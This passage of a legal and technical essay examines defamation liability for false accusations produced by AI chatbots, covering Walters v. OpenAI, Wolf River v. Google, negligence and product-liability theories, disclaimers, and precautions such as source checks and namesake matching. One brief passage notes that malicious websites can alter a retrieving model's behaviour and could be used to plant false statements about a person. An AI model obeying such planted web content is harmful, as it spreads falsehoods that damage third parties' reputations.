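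The evidence about what Riehl believed was less one-sided than this suggests. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he disbelieved the message about internet access because later answers contradicted it. OpenAI quoted the same deposition to show that he "knew something was off". Both could be true, since Riehl could have distrusted the output and still begun to wonder about Walters, the friend it accused. At summary judgment a court must read the evidence in favor of the party resisting the motion, so there is a decent argument that a jury should have decided what Riehl believed.

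The second ground was fault. Cason classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, but she held that he could not prove even negligence. Georgia law measures a publisher's care by the skill and experience that members of its profession normally use. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all the major language models can hallucinate, that OpenAI had worked extensively to reduce the problem, partly by fine-tuning its models with human feedback, and that no developer could feasibly check every answer as the model generated it. Walters offered no expert to contradict him. Walters asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI had disputed negligence under a separate heading.

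Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because of its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucination and its "robust and recurrent warnings" to users. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes both phrases from her order.

The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that Walters's lawyer argued a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that Walters had found no case in which a publisher was negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. Such a rule would be "strict liability, not negligence", because a developer would have to pay for every error however careful it had been.

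This holding seems right, but it is narrower than it sounds. Every newspaper editor knows that the paper will print some false statements next year, and nobody considers the editor negligent for publishing anyway. A developer knows much more if its tests show that 60% of its model's accusations against county officials are false. It could fix the model's responses to that type of query or have the model abstain, and a court that faulted it for doing neither would not be imposing strict liability.

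Cason also rejected the claim of actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that she distinguished awareness that a mistake was possible from awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. That distinction makes it harder for a plaintiff to use the error rate for a whole class of outputs to prove that a company doubted one accusation. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads her as implying that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. If so, she went too far, because a company can work hard to reduce hallucination in general and still leave up one accusation it knows is false.

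The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. Presumed damages would have required actual malice, and Georgia bars punitive damages when the plaintiff has not asked for a correction. Walters argued that asking would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and a chatbot cannot retract what it told one user in an earlier session.

*Walters* settles very little. Cason's order comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges. The court found that the only reader disbelieved the output. Nobody had asked OpenAI to correct it, and the plaintiff claimed no injury. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists harder cases still pending, involving users who do not know that chatbots hallucinate, falsehoods that reach millions, and companies that ignore repeated warnings.

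The most important gap for a developer is that Walters proposed no rival standard of care. He could have found one in the chat log. ChatGPT's first response to the link was correct, and the errors started when Riehl repeated the request. An expert might have testified that OpenAI could have made this offline version give a fixed reply to any prompt containing a web address, at almost no cost. OpenAI might have replied that people often paste a link next to the text they want summarized, so the rule would have blocked useful answers. Cason would then have had two accounts of reasonable care to compare.

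### When the industry sets its own standard

Under the Georgia rule from *Gettner v. Fitzgerald* (2009), which OpenAI quoted in its memorandum, the standard of care is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". A plaintiff would normally prove that standard through a qualified expert.

Judging care by industry custom works tolerably well for newspapers, because there are many of them and a retired editor can testify about how many sources editors usually require before accusing someone of theft. But only a handful of companies build the most capable language models. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the "big dog", essentially sets the standard by which courts would judge it, while smaller firms without its resources might fall short. He also expects expensive arguments about which firms belong to the industry and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer method that works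 better than the usual one.

The industry may also have no custom of measuring false accusations. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give no separate rate for false statements about people. If the companies' private practice is the same, a developer that never measures false accusations is following custom. White's evidence had a similar gap, because the passages OpenAI quoted concern its efforts against hallucination as a whole. A company can lead the industry in reducing hallucination overall and still do badly on questions about dentists and county treasurers.

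The classic answer to this problem is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court decision of 1932. In 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two of the coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the masters would have heard the weather forecasts and probably taken shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that most tug companies did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what is required. He noted that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and that one tug company had already equipped its fleet.

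The Swiss team behind Apertus is a plausible counterpart to that line of tugs, because it tested its model for defamation of private people before releasing it. If a public research project can run such a test, a company with billions in revenue will struggle to argue that it is impractical. But Hand also relied on the radio working reliably, and outsiders can't judge how well the Apertus test works without published rates.

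*The T.J. Hooper* states the usual rule for negligence, but courts have traditionally treated doctors differently, and a doctor who follows accepted medical practice has usually met the standard. Georgia applies the language of the professions to publishers, so a developer could reasonably argue that industry custom should be close to conclusive in its case too. The argument is weaker for AI companies than for doctors, because medicine has licensing boards and many practitioners with no stake in a colleague's lawsuit, whereas a few competing developers all save money if none of them runs a particular test. The phrase "to a substantial degree" also stops short of making custom conclusive.

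### Weighing a precaution against the harm

If custom is not conclusive, a court needs another way to decide which precautions a developer should have taken. Hand supplied one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The question was whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. Hand wrote B for the burden of the precaution, P for the probability of an accident without it, and L for the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

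B < P × L.

A developer faces thousands of possible accidents a year rather than one, so P × L becomes the number of harmful accusations that a precaution would prevent, multiplied by the average harm from each. The measured error rate helps estimate that number.

Suppose a developer is considering an automatic check on accusations against named people. It would cost $50,000 a year to run. It would also block some true answers, such as a contractor's real conviction for fraud, and the developer puts their value to users at $1 million. The average harm from a false accusation is $5,000. (All these figures are invented.)

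| | Check prevents 800 accusations a year | Check prevents 80 accusations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the check | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of true answers blocked | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total burden | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Harm prevented, at $5,000 each | $4,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Leaving out the check | Negligent | Not negligent |

The verdict changes at 210 accusations, where the harm prevented equals the burden. A developer that does not know whether its check would stop 80 accusations or 800 cannot tell whether the harm prevented would exceed the burden, and if it never measured the rate, the plaintiff's expert may be the first to do so.

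Nearly all of the burden is lost true answers. It is fair to count them even though users, rather than the developer, bear most of that loss, because the formula is about what is reasonable for everyone affected, and defamation law requires fault at all because of the fear of suppressing true speech. But nobody sells true answers about contractors one at a time, so their value is the easiest figure to inflate. If the blocked answers are worth $300,000, the total burden falls to $350,000, and leaving out the check is negligent even if it would prevent only 80 accusations.

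The $5,000 is uncertain too. Perhaps 790 of the 800 accusations reach someone who disbelieves or forgets them, as happened with Riehl, and the other ten each cause a person to lose a job and $400,000. The average is still $5,000, and it is the right figure for a decision made in advance because the developer cannot know which ten accusations will cause the harm. An error rate doesn't measure how the harm is distributed, so the developer also has to estimate how often a reader believes an accusation and acts on it.

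A developer can also get the wrong answer by considering only one version of the precaution. In the case where the check prevents 80 accusations, suppose that 60 of them concern people who share a name with a criminal, and that a check limited to such names would still cost $50,000 to run but would block only $100,000 worth of true answers. The narrow check costs $150,000 in total and prevents $300,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Extending it to everyone would prevent another $100,000 of harm but block another $900,000 worth of true answers, so reasonable care does not require that. A company that finds a filter too expensive to apply to every question therefore still needs error rates by query class to find out where a narrow check is worthwhile.

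Courts seldom ask juries to do this arithmetic. Judges tell jurors to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and lawyers argue about costs and risks in words rather than numbers. This is partly because reputations have no market price. Also, the formula permits a company to leave 80 people a year exposed to false accusations because protecting them would cost too much, and jurors may find that hard to accept when one of those people is the plaintiff.

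### A safer design

Product liability law applies a similar comparison to the product instead of its makers. The usual reference is section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A soda bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Thin glass in every bottle is a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the bottle "not reasonably safe". A product can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings.

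A hallucination is closer to a design defect than a manufacturing defect, because the model produces false answers in the same way as true ones. A plaintiff would therefore have to propose a better design. Plaintiffs would prefer to treat the false answer as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle from a sound batch, because the maker's care would then be irrelevant.

The law professor Nina Brown argues for this approach in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). She says a developer will almost never have the state of mind that defamation law requires, so she would ask instead whether the developer designed the model "in a way that made it likely to generate defamatory statements". Her examples are training on datasets full of false content, favoring sensational material over accurate material, and failing to test the model or take steps against hallucination.

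Failing to test differs from the other examples, which describe choices that a plaintiff's expert could reverse to see what happens. A test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result, so a missing test is better described as careless conduct than as a product defect.

In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes a chatbot that made a false accusation of plagiarism but withdrew it when he asked for more detail. He suggests that a reasonable alternative design might recheck such statements automatically, since many users will never ask a follow-up question.

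An expert could compare the model with and without an automatic recheck. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions about county officials, the model made 12 false accusations and 8 true ones. Suppose that with the recheck it makes 2 false accusations and 7 true ones. The recheck then removes ten false accusations and loses one true one. If it costs only a fraction of a cent per answer, the developer will struggle to defend leaving it out. Refusing every question about county officials would remove all 12 false accusations but also lose all 8 true ones, so it is a much less convincing alternative.

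Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), of New York University's law school, put a version of this idea to the *Walters* court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*. They supported neither side and complained that both offered "all-or-nothing answers". They proposed using product liability to judge a developer's design decisions before release, and agency law, which covers people who act through others, to judge its oversight afterwards. This division is sensible because a developer may have no practical way to prevent an error before release but an easy way to stop it once people report it. Walters, however, had given Cason no evidence of an alternative design or a failure of oversight.

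For private figures, a design claim adds little to a negligence claim, since both tests weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. It would help public figures more, because if it worked they would not have to prove actual malice. Kaminski calls this "a sort of hack". She is not sure it would survive the Supreme Court's decision about threats in *Counterman*, though she thinks the Court's reasoning leaves some room for it. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) is at least as serious an obstacle. The preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a crude parody, and the Court required actual malice even though his remaining claim was for emotional distress and not libel. Courts would probably also require it of a senator who presented a defamation claim as a design defect claim.

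*Gertz* also limits claims by private figures, because it forbids states to impose liability for defamation without fault. A court therefore could not use the cracked-bottle theory to hold a developer liable for a hallucination regardless of how careful the developer had been. *Gertz* probably allows design-defect liability, at least in states that require a reasonable alternative design, because a developer that left out a feasible and worthwhile safeguard was at fault in the ordinary sense.

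### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

All of this assumes that product liability covers what a chatbot writes. The leading case against that is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* picked and ate a poisonous species, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability covers a physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check those ideas. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

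A language model falls on both sides of that distinction. It is software, and if it outputs a made-up criminal conviction, it has arguably failed to work as designed. But the plaintiff, like the mushroom pickers, is complaining about what a sentence means.

Kaminski's review also covers Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), which deals with answers that cause physical injury. Bambauer thinks a developer should not be liable when an answer resembles a passage in a book, as in *Winter*, but might owe a higher duty when it resembles professional advice on law or medicine. She also draws what she calls a "useful, if strained analogy" to parents whose "wandering precocious children" get into trouble. Parents are not liable merely because a child breaks a window, but they may be if they know he throws stones at the neighbors' house every afternoon and do nothing.

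The comparison with parents fits defamation better than the comparisons with books and advice. The book analogy protects developers too much, because *Winter* concerned readers who were hurt by following a book, and publishers have always been liable to people their books defame. The advice analogy explains a duty to the user, but the person a chatbot defames is usually not part of the conversation. A parent's liability for negligent supervision protects third parties. Applied to developers, this standard also focuses on whether they look for and correct recurring errors, and it is consistent with *Cason*'s holding that a single mistake does not prove negligence.

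American courts have begun to let product liability claims against chatbots proceed, mostly over physical and psychological harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a companion chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas and expression in it. A defamation plaintiff would therefore have to base the claim on a missing safeguard rather than on the defamatory sentence itself, and a court may see little difference between the two.

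In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The name reflects the plaintiffs' allegations and does not establish that ChatGPT is a product. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, the AI LEAD Act was the first federal bill to classify AI systems explicitly as products, and it would let people sue in federal court for harm that AI systems cause. The bill has not become law. If it did, it would settle whether AI systems are products, but *Gertz* and *Sullivan* would still apply to defamation.

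An article in Lawfare argues that the old distinction between products, which are usually tangible, and services suits AI badly, and that courts should look instead to the principles behind product liability. Those principles support covering chatbots, since the developer is best placed to find a flaw and can spread the cost of fixing it over millions of users. But product liability traditionally compensates people for bodily harm and damaged property, and usually leaves purely financial loss to other branches of law. Brown thinks she can overcome this obstacle, but harm to reputation is not an obvious fit.

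The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It will do little for people whom a chatbot defames, because it doesn't cover injury to reputation. It compensates for death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data. Someone who became clinically depressed after a chatbot called him a murderer might have a claim for the depression, but someone who only lost clients would have to sue under a different law.

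He might also face a European rule similar to the one in *Winter*. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader injured her skin, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

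### Disclaimers

While Riehl was using ChatGPT, it displayed a warning below the text box that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Cason relied on such warnings in holding that the output did not state facts and in finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there will be no more cases of this kind, because every developer can display one. In *Starbuck*, at least, disclaimers did not get the case dismissed before discovery.

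*Large Libel Models*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that warning users about possible errors should not prevent liability. A user who accepts the terms of service may give up his own right to sue over errors, but he cannot give up the rights of the person the chatbot defames. An accusation is also still a statement of fact when it comes with an admission of uncertainty. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester cannot protect itself by adding that the report might be inaccurate, let alone by printing a general warning on its front page. Under the traditional rule, a person who repeats a rumor can be liable even if he says he does not believe it.

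Volokh accepts that a label can work if it tells readers that the text is fiction. AEI describes OpenAI's position in *Walters* as amounting to this, since users would have to treat ChatGPT's output as fiction. But developers do not market chatbots as fiction writers. Musser and colleagues urged the court to weigh OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as reliable alongside its warnings, and to consider that the chatbot had contradicted its own statement that it could not read the link.

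Volokh's argument is stronger for ordinary users. Cason's reasoning depended heavily on the fact that Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. A landlord who asks about a prospective tenant has nothing to compare the answer with, and he sees the same warning under the correct answers he gets every day. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust chatbots and rely on them at work. Each improvement in accuracy gives readers more reason to ignore the warning, which makes the remaining errors more damaging.

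The parties in *Walters* also disagreed about what the warnings showed about OpenAI's state of mind. OpenAI said the warnings showed care and ruled out reckless disregard. Walters compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" and then tells the story. He added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

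The comparison does not establish actual malice. The gossip doubts the story she is telling, whereas OpenAI's warning appeared under every answer, true or false, so it does not show that OpenAI doubted the statement about Walters in particular. Altman's remark was just as general. The warning does prove that OpenAI foresaw errors about people. That matters for negligence, because a developer that gives such a warning can hardly argue later that a false accusation was unforeseeable.

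Whether the warning also counts as care depends on what else the developer could have done. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of its product may not simply warn about it and leave a significant risk in place. A sign reading "Keep hands clear" does not excuse a company that could have fitted a cheap guard over the blade. The rule is even more compelling in defamation, because the person at risk never sees the warning and has to hope that a stranger will read it and check the claim.

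A developer could measure how often that happens. Suppose an experiment shows that the warning leads three readers in ten to verify an accusation before acting on it. In the earlier example, with 800 harmful accusations a year, the warning would prevent 240 and leave 560, which would do $2.8 million of harm. The automatic check would prevent nearly all of that harm for $1.05 million, so a developer that relied on the warning alone would still be negligent. If the check could prevent only 80 accusations to begin with, the warning might be all that reasonable care requires.

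## Precautions that reduce false statements about people

The $50,000 automatic check in the last example is hypothetical, but a plaintiff's expert can point to several real precautions. Some change the model during training, some control which documents it uses to answer, and others check the finished answer before the user receives it. Most published measurements cover factual errors in general, so a developer usually has to infer how a precaution would affect false accusations.

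### Training a model to abstain

To train a model to abstain, a developer asks it thousands of questions with known answers, several times each. The developer then trains it on examples that give the answer to questions it usually got right and "I don't know" to questions it usually got wrong. The developer can also score the model's practice answers so that a wrong answer loses more points than an abstention, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

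A more ambitious precaution is to have the model attach a confidence to each answer. The model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A deployer can then require different levels of confidence for different questions, perhaps 70% for the year a senator was first elected and 99% for whether a dentist has been to prison.

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated about the people most at risk. Suppose it gives 240 answers with 90% confidence each, and 216 of them (90%) are correct. If 200 of the answers are about film stars and 196 of those are correct, then only 20 of the other 40, which are about county officials, are correct. Developers therefore have to base any confidence threshold for accusations on calibration within the relevant class of query.

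Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, so a developer can build a strong model that rarely guesses. The scores don't show which training method achieved this, or how the models would do on questions about dentists.

Abstention suppresses some true answers, since a model that is 95% sure of a real criminal conviction will withhold it under a 99% threshold. It also does little to prevent confusion between people who share a name. If the training text contained hundreds of reports about an arsonist, the model may confidently attribute his crimes to a dentist of the same name when a user asks about the dentist.

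### Answering from retrieved documents

To ground a model's answer in documents, the system turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves some pages and adds their text to the model's input. It then instructs the model to answer from that text and to link each claim to its source. This should help a good deal when the question is about a little-known person, because the facts may be on a web page even if the model learned almost nothing about that person in training.

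The best recent evidence that search reduces false statements about people is the biography test in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Error rates were much lower with search on, though OpenAI published search-on results for fewer models. Everyone in the test has a Wikipedia article, so the benefit for people without one could be larger or smaller. For a company that already runs a search engine, the extra cost of search is modest.

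Grounding can fail even when the search works. Henderson and colleagues warned that a model may misrepresent the content it retrieves, and that the content is only as reliable as its source. They also described malicious websites that altered a model's behavior when it read them. Someone with a grudge against a neighbor could presumably exploit the same weakness to make a model produce false statements about that neighbor.

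A stricter design outputs only passages copied from the sources, which nearly rules out invention. But an accurately copied passage can still mislead without its context. Henderson and colleagues found a case in which Google answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a website's list of what *not* to do. A system could make the same error about a person by copying "embezzled $2 million" from a sentence that begins "Prosecutors withdrew their claim that she".

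### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. According to the complaint in its *Summons* (2025), the company's employees found in September 2024 that an AI Overview, one of Google's AI-written search summaries, described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company.

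The Overview cited four pages. Two were a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer review on Angie's List. The other two, the attorney general's April 2022 announcement and a KROC News report, were about a real lawsuit against other solar companies and lenders. Wolf River was not among the ten parties listed in the announcement. The most likely explanation is that the system merged pages about Wolf River with pages about that lawsuit.

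Google's autocomplete made things worse by suggesting searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Anyone who clicked on that suggestion allegedly read that the state had sued lenders "including Wolf River Electric" and had returned over $300,000 to consumers. A developer can sometimes argue that a user provoked a falsehood with a leading question, but that argument is much weaker if its own product suggested the question.

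The company says customers cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, because of the Overviews. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that executives tried Google's correction tools without success before suing. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", but a search on November 11, 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

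No court has ruled on whether Google was at fault. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). No later ruling was known as of early December 2026. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of lost business. If so, it would only need to show negligence to recover those losses, and its expert would have to explain what a careful company would have done.

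### Checking each claim against its source

The obvious precaution is to check every claim against the page cited for it. The system splits the draft answer into separate claims and has a second model judge whether the cited passage supports each one. It then deletes or rewrites any claim that fails.

Such a check, if strict enough, should have caught the Wolf River claim. A simple search for the company's name would have rejected the attorney general's announcement and the KROC report, since neither mentions Wolf River, but it might not have rejected the other two pages. Although PPC Land writes that none of the sources mentioned the company, the complaint alleges this only about the announcement and the KROC report. The claim might therefore have passed a check that accepted a mention of Wolf River on one page and of the lawsuit on another. A stricter check would have required a single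 passage stating that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, and no such passage existed if the complaint is right.

Requiring a single passage to support each claim also removes some true claims. The KROC report explains that the company Brio changed its name to Bello and then to Avolta. If one page reported a judgment against Avolta and only another page recorded the name change, the strict check would delete a true statement about Brio. That loss seems acceptable for accusations.

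The check also has to detect exaggeration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes plaintiffs who say that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents. The documents exist and concern the right people, so the summaries would pass a check that only tests whether a page discusses the same person and subject. The second model has to distinguish between "charged", "sued", "settled" and "convicted".

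Checking only the accusations keeps the cost down. If 150,000 of 10 million answers contain an accusation and each cites four pages, the system has to make 600,000 comparisons. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $600. Users would also have a short delay.

Developers don't seem to have published how many false accusations such a check catches. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from AI search engines. That test is too old to describe current products, but similar complaints continue. Bot Mutiny reports that the Overview about James Keene's supposed life sentence ended with "according to Wikipedia", and Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

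Linking to sources doesn't replace checking a statement. In 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for an Overview that accused two German publishers of dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the system had confused them with other companies. Here too, autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". Google argued that users could verify the sources through the links, but Richard Connor of the broadcaster DW reports that the judges rejected this because the Overview was a self-contained statement. Google said it would appeal, and American courts need not follow a German one, but the judges' reasoning about links seems right in either country.

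### Checking that quotations and articles exist

Volokh's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a company might be negligent if it doesn't check that the quotations its program outputs exist in the training data. The program would search its sources for the words of any quotation it attributes to a real person or publication. When a product answers from web pages, its sources include the pages it has just retrieved, which makes the search trivial.

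The system can check cited articles the same way, by opening the link or looking up the title in an index and comparing the author, publication and date. This would have stopped ChatGPT from accusing a professor of sexual misconduct, because the article it cited doesn't exist.

A text search for a quotation takes little computation and its result is easy to interpret, which is rare among these precautions. The search has to allow for inexact matches, since a quotation may be translated or contain an ellipsis, and it can miss a genuine quotation from a newspaper behind a paywall. Indexing an entire training corpus takes more computation than searching four web pages. A match also doesn't prove that the right person said the words.

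If the check proves infeasible, Volokh suggests that the program stop using quotation marks outside fiction, because readers take them to mean that the words are real. That reduces the damage from an invented quotation, but if a source quotes a prosecutor as calling someone a thief, removing the quotation marks can turn the prosecutor's accusation into the chatbot's own. Leaving out the quotation altogether would usually be safer.

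Volokh proposed this check in 2023, when most of the quotations chatbots gave him in many of his tests were wrong. Current models may well do much better, in which case the check would prevent fewer errors. But it uses so few resources that a developer would still need a good reason not to run it on quotations about misconduct.

### Telling namesakes apart

An accurate report about the wrong person can pass every check described so far. Bing stated that Jeffery Battle "was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" after pleading guilty to seditious conspiracy, but that was a different person, Jeffrey Battle. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court sent Jeffery Battle's case to arbitration, and the docket showed no outcome when the article appeared.

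To avoid confusing people who share a name, a system compares identifying details in the user's question with those in each document, such as age, town, occupation, employer and middle name. It attributes an accusation to the person in the question only if enough details match and none conflict. Otherwise it asks the user which person they mean or leaves the accusation out.

It may take more than a name and a town to identify someone. Suppose 40 adults in a state are called Daniel Marsh, and one of them has a conviction for arson. If a user gives only the name and is equally likely to mean any of them, the chance that the user means the arsonist is 1 in 40. If the user adds the town, where the arsonist and nine of the others live, the chance rises only to 1 in 10. The real chance may be higher because people ask more often about someone in the news, but a match on name and town is still poor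 evidence that an accusation concerns the right man.

A rule requiring names to match exactly in spelling would have helped Jeffery Battle, but it would fail whenever a newspaper misspelled a name. Identifying details can also be out of date, and many court reports give almost none. There seems to be no published figure for how often current assistants confuse people who share a name, so a developer would have to measure its own error rate.

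Withholding ambiguous names mainly harms people and firms with common names. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that answer engines will become more cautious after the Munich ruling and stop naming ambiguous businesses. No data supports this forecast, but a plumber called Smith & Sons could plausibly disappear from recommendations because another Smith & Sons once went to court.

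### Repeated samples and internal signals

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for a birthday. A detector can use this by generating, say, ten answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely they vary. A common measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If four of ten answers mention arson, three mention fraud, two mention assault and one mentions no crime, H is about 1.28. If all ten mention arson, H is 0. The system blocks the accusation when H exceeds some limit.

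Generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one. If 2% of answers contain an accusation and the system generates nine more only in those cases, the total cost rises by about 18%.

The detector is weak against falsehoods that the model repeats consistently. Wolf River's complaint quotes several Overviews for different searches. Some dated the start of the lawsuit to 2022 and one to March 2024, but all included the claim that the attorney general was suing the company. A detector would probably have flagged the date but not the accusation. In the earlier example of 12 false accusations, it would also have missed the four most urgent ones, which appeared all 20 times.

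Another kind of detector, called a probe, uses the model's internal computations. Researchers record the numbers the network computes while producing answers labeled true or false, then train a small program to recognize the patterns that accompany false ones. A probe adds little delay because it runs while the model is writing. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a deployer that rents a model from another company usually lacks. A probe trained on questions about geography also may not work on questions about criminal records.

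There seem to be no published results on how well either kind of detector catches false accusations against little-known people. A developer can reasonably use them to choose which answers to check more closely, but relying on one alone would be unwise.

### Stricter rules for accusations

A developer can also hold statements about crime or misconduct to a higher standard. A classifier first flags any sentence that accuses an identifiable person. The system then looks for a court record or an established news report, checks that the source concerns the same person, and checks that the wording matches the stage the case has reached. Depending on the result, it gives the accusation with its source, provides only a link, or omits the accusation. Volokh suggests a simple form of this, an automatic recheck of allegations of misconduct.

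The closest published evidence comes from checks on Apertus 1.5, the Swiss open model, but they tested the model's training as a whole rather than a separate rule. The model's trouble with the invented lawsuit in Serbian suggests that a classifier, too, needs testing in every language the product supports. A classifier can also miss an insinuation, or an accusation phrased as a question.

### One answer from start to finish

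Suppose a user asks whether Daniel Marsh, a dentist in Ashby, has ever been in trouble with the law. He hasn't, but in 2019 a court sentenced another Daniel Marsh, a roofer from the same town, to four years in prison for arson. The model's search finds the dental practice's website and a newspaper report of the roofer's trial. The model drafts an answer stating that the dentist served four years for arson and that the judge called him "a danger to this town".

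| Check | What it has to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 94% confidence from memory; 99% required for accusations | The system searches instead of answering from memory |
| Grounding | The practice's website and the trial report | The model merges the two men in its draft |
| Claim against source | A report that Daniel Marsh of Ashby received four years for arson | Passes the conviction; changes "served" to "was sentenced to" |
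| Quotation | The judge's words in the report | Exact match; passes |
| Namesakes | A dentist in the question, a roofer in the report | Conflict; rejects the match |
| Repeated samples | Nine of ten drafts mention the conviction | Little variation; passes |
| Rule for accusations | A conviction without a confirmed identity | Removes the conviction |

Without the namesake check, the user would have received a false accusation with a working link, the right sentence and a genuine quotation. If the newspaper had not mentioned the roofer's occupation, the check would have had no conflict to detect. The rule for accusations could still have removed the conviction, but only if it required more than a matching name and town.

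The final answer should state that the search found no criminal case against the dentist, but not that he has a clean record, because two web pages can't establish that. Whether to mention the roofer is harder to decide. The explanation would help a user who later finds the newspaper report, but it may make a user who would never have found it wonder about his dentist. Mentioning the roofer seems best when the report appears near the top of an ordinary search.

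A varied set of checks works better than several of the same kind. Suppose 1,000 draft accusations are false, 600 because the model invented them and 400 because it confused two people. A source check that catches 80% of the inventions and none of the confusions leaves 120 + 400 = 520 false accusations. Adding a second source check that catches 80% of the remaining inventions leaves 24 + 400 = 424. Adding a namesake check instead, one that catches 70% of the confusions, leaves 120 + 120 = 240.

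### What users lose when accusations disappear

Many accusations are true, and people have good reasons to ask about them. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord has a record of illegal evictions, and a voter may want to know whether a candidate has taken bribes.

In a hypothetical example, a model drafts 10,000 accusations a month, of which 9,000 are true. Requiring one reliable source about the right person removes 800 false accusations and 450 true ones. Also requiring a court judgment removes another 100 false accusations but another 4,000 true ones, or 40 true accusations for each additional false one.

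Those 4,000 would disproportionately include misconduct that a newspaper had documented but no prosecutor had pursued, and claims that a rich defendant had settled before judgment. The rule would benefit an executive who had paid five women to drop their lawsuits, but not a petty thief with a conviction. Powerful people are also better able to threaten a developer until it widens the rule.

MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that the pressure to suppress true speech may be stronger on AI developers than on the *New York Times* in *Sullivan*. Unlike a newspaper, which can review every sentence before printing it, a developer cannot review every output and has to use blunt tools. This worry is reasonable, but the checks in this section are less blunt than the paper assumes. A source check would have removed the claim about Wolf River and kept the true reports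 about Brio.

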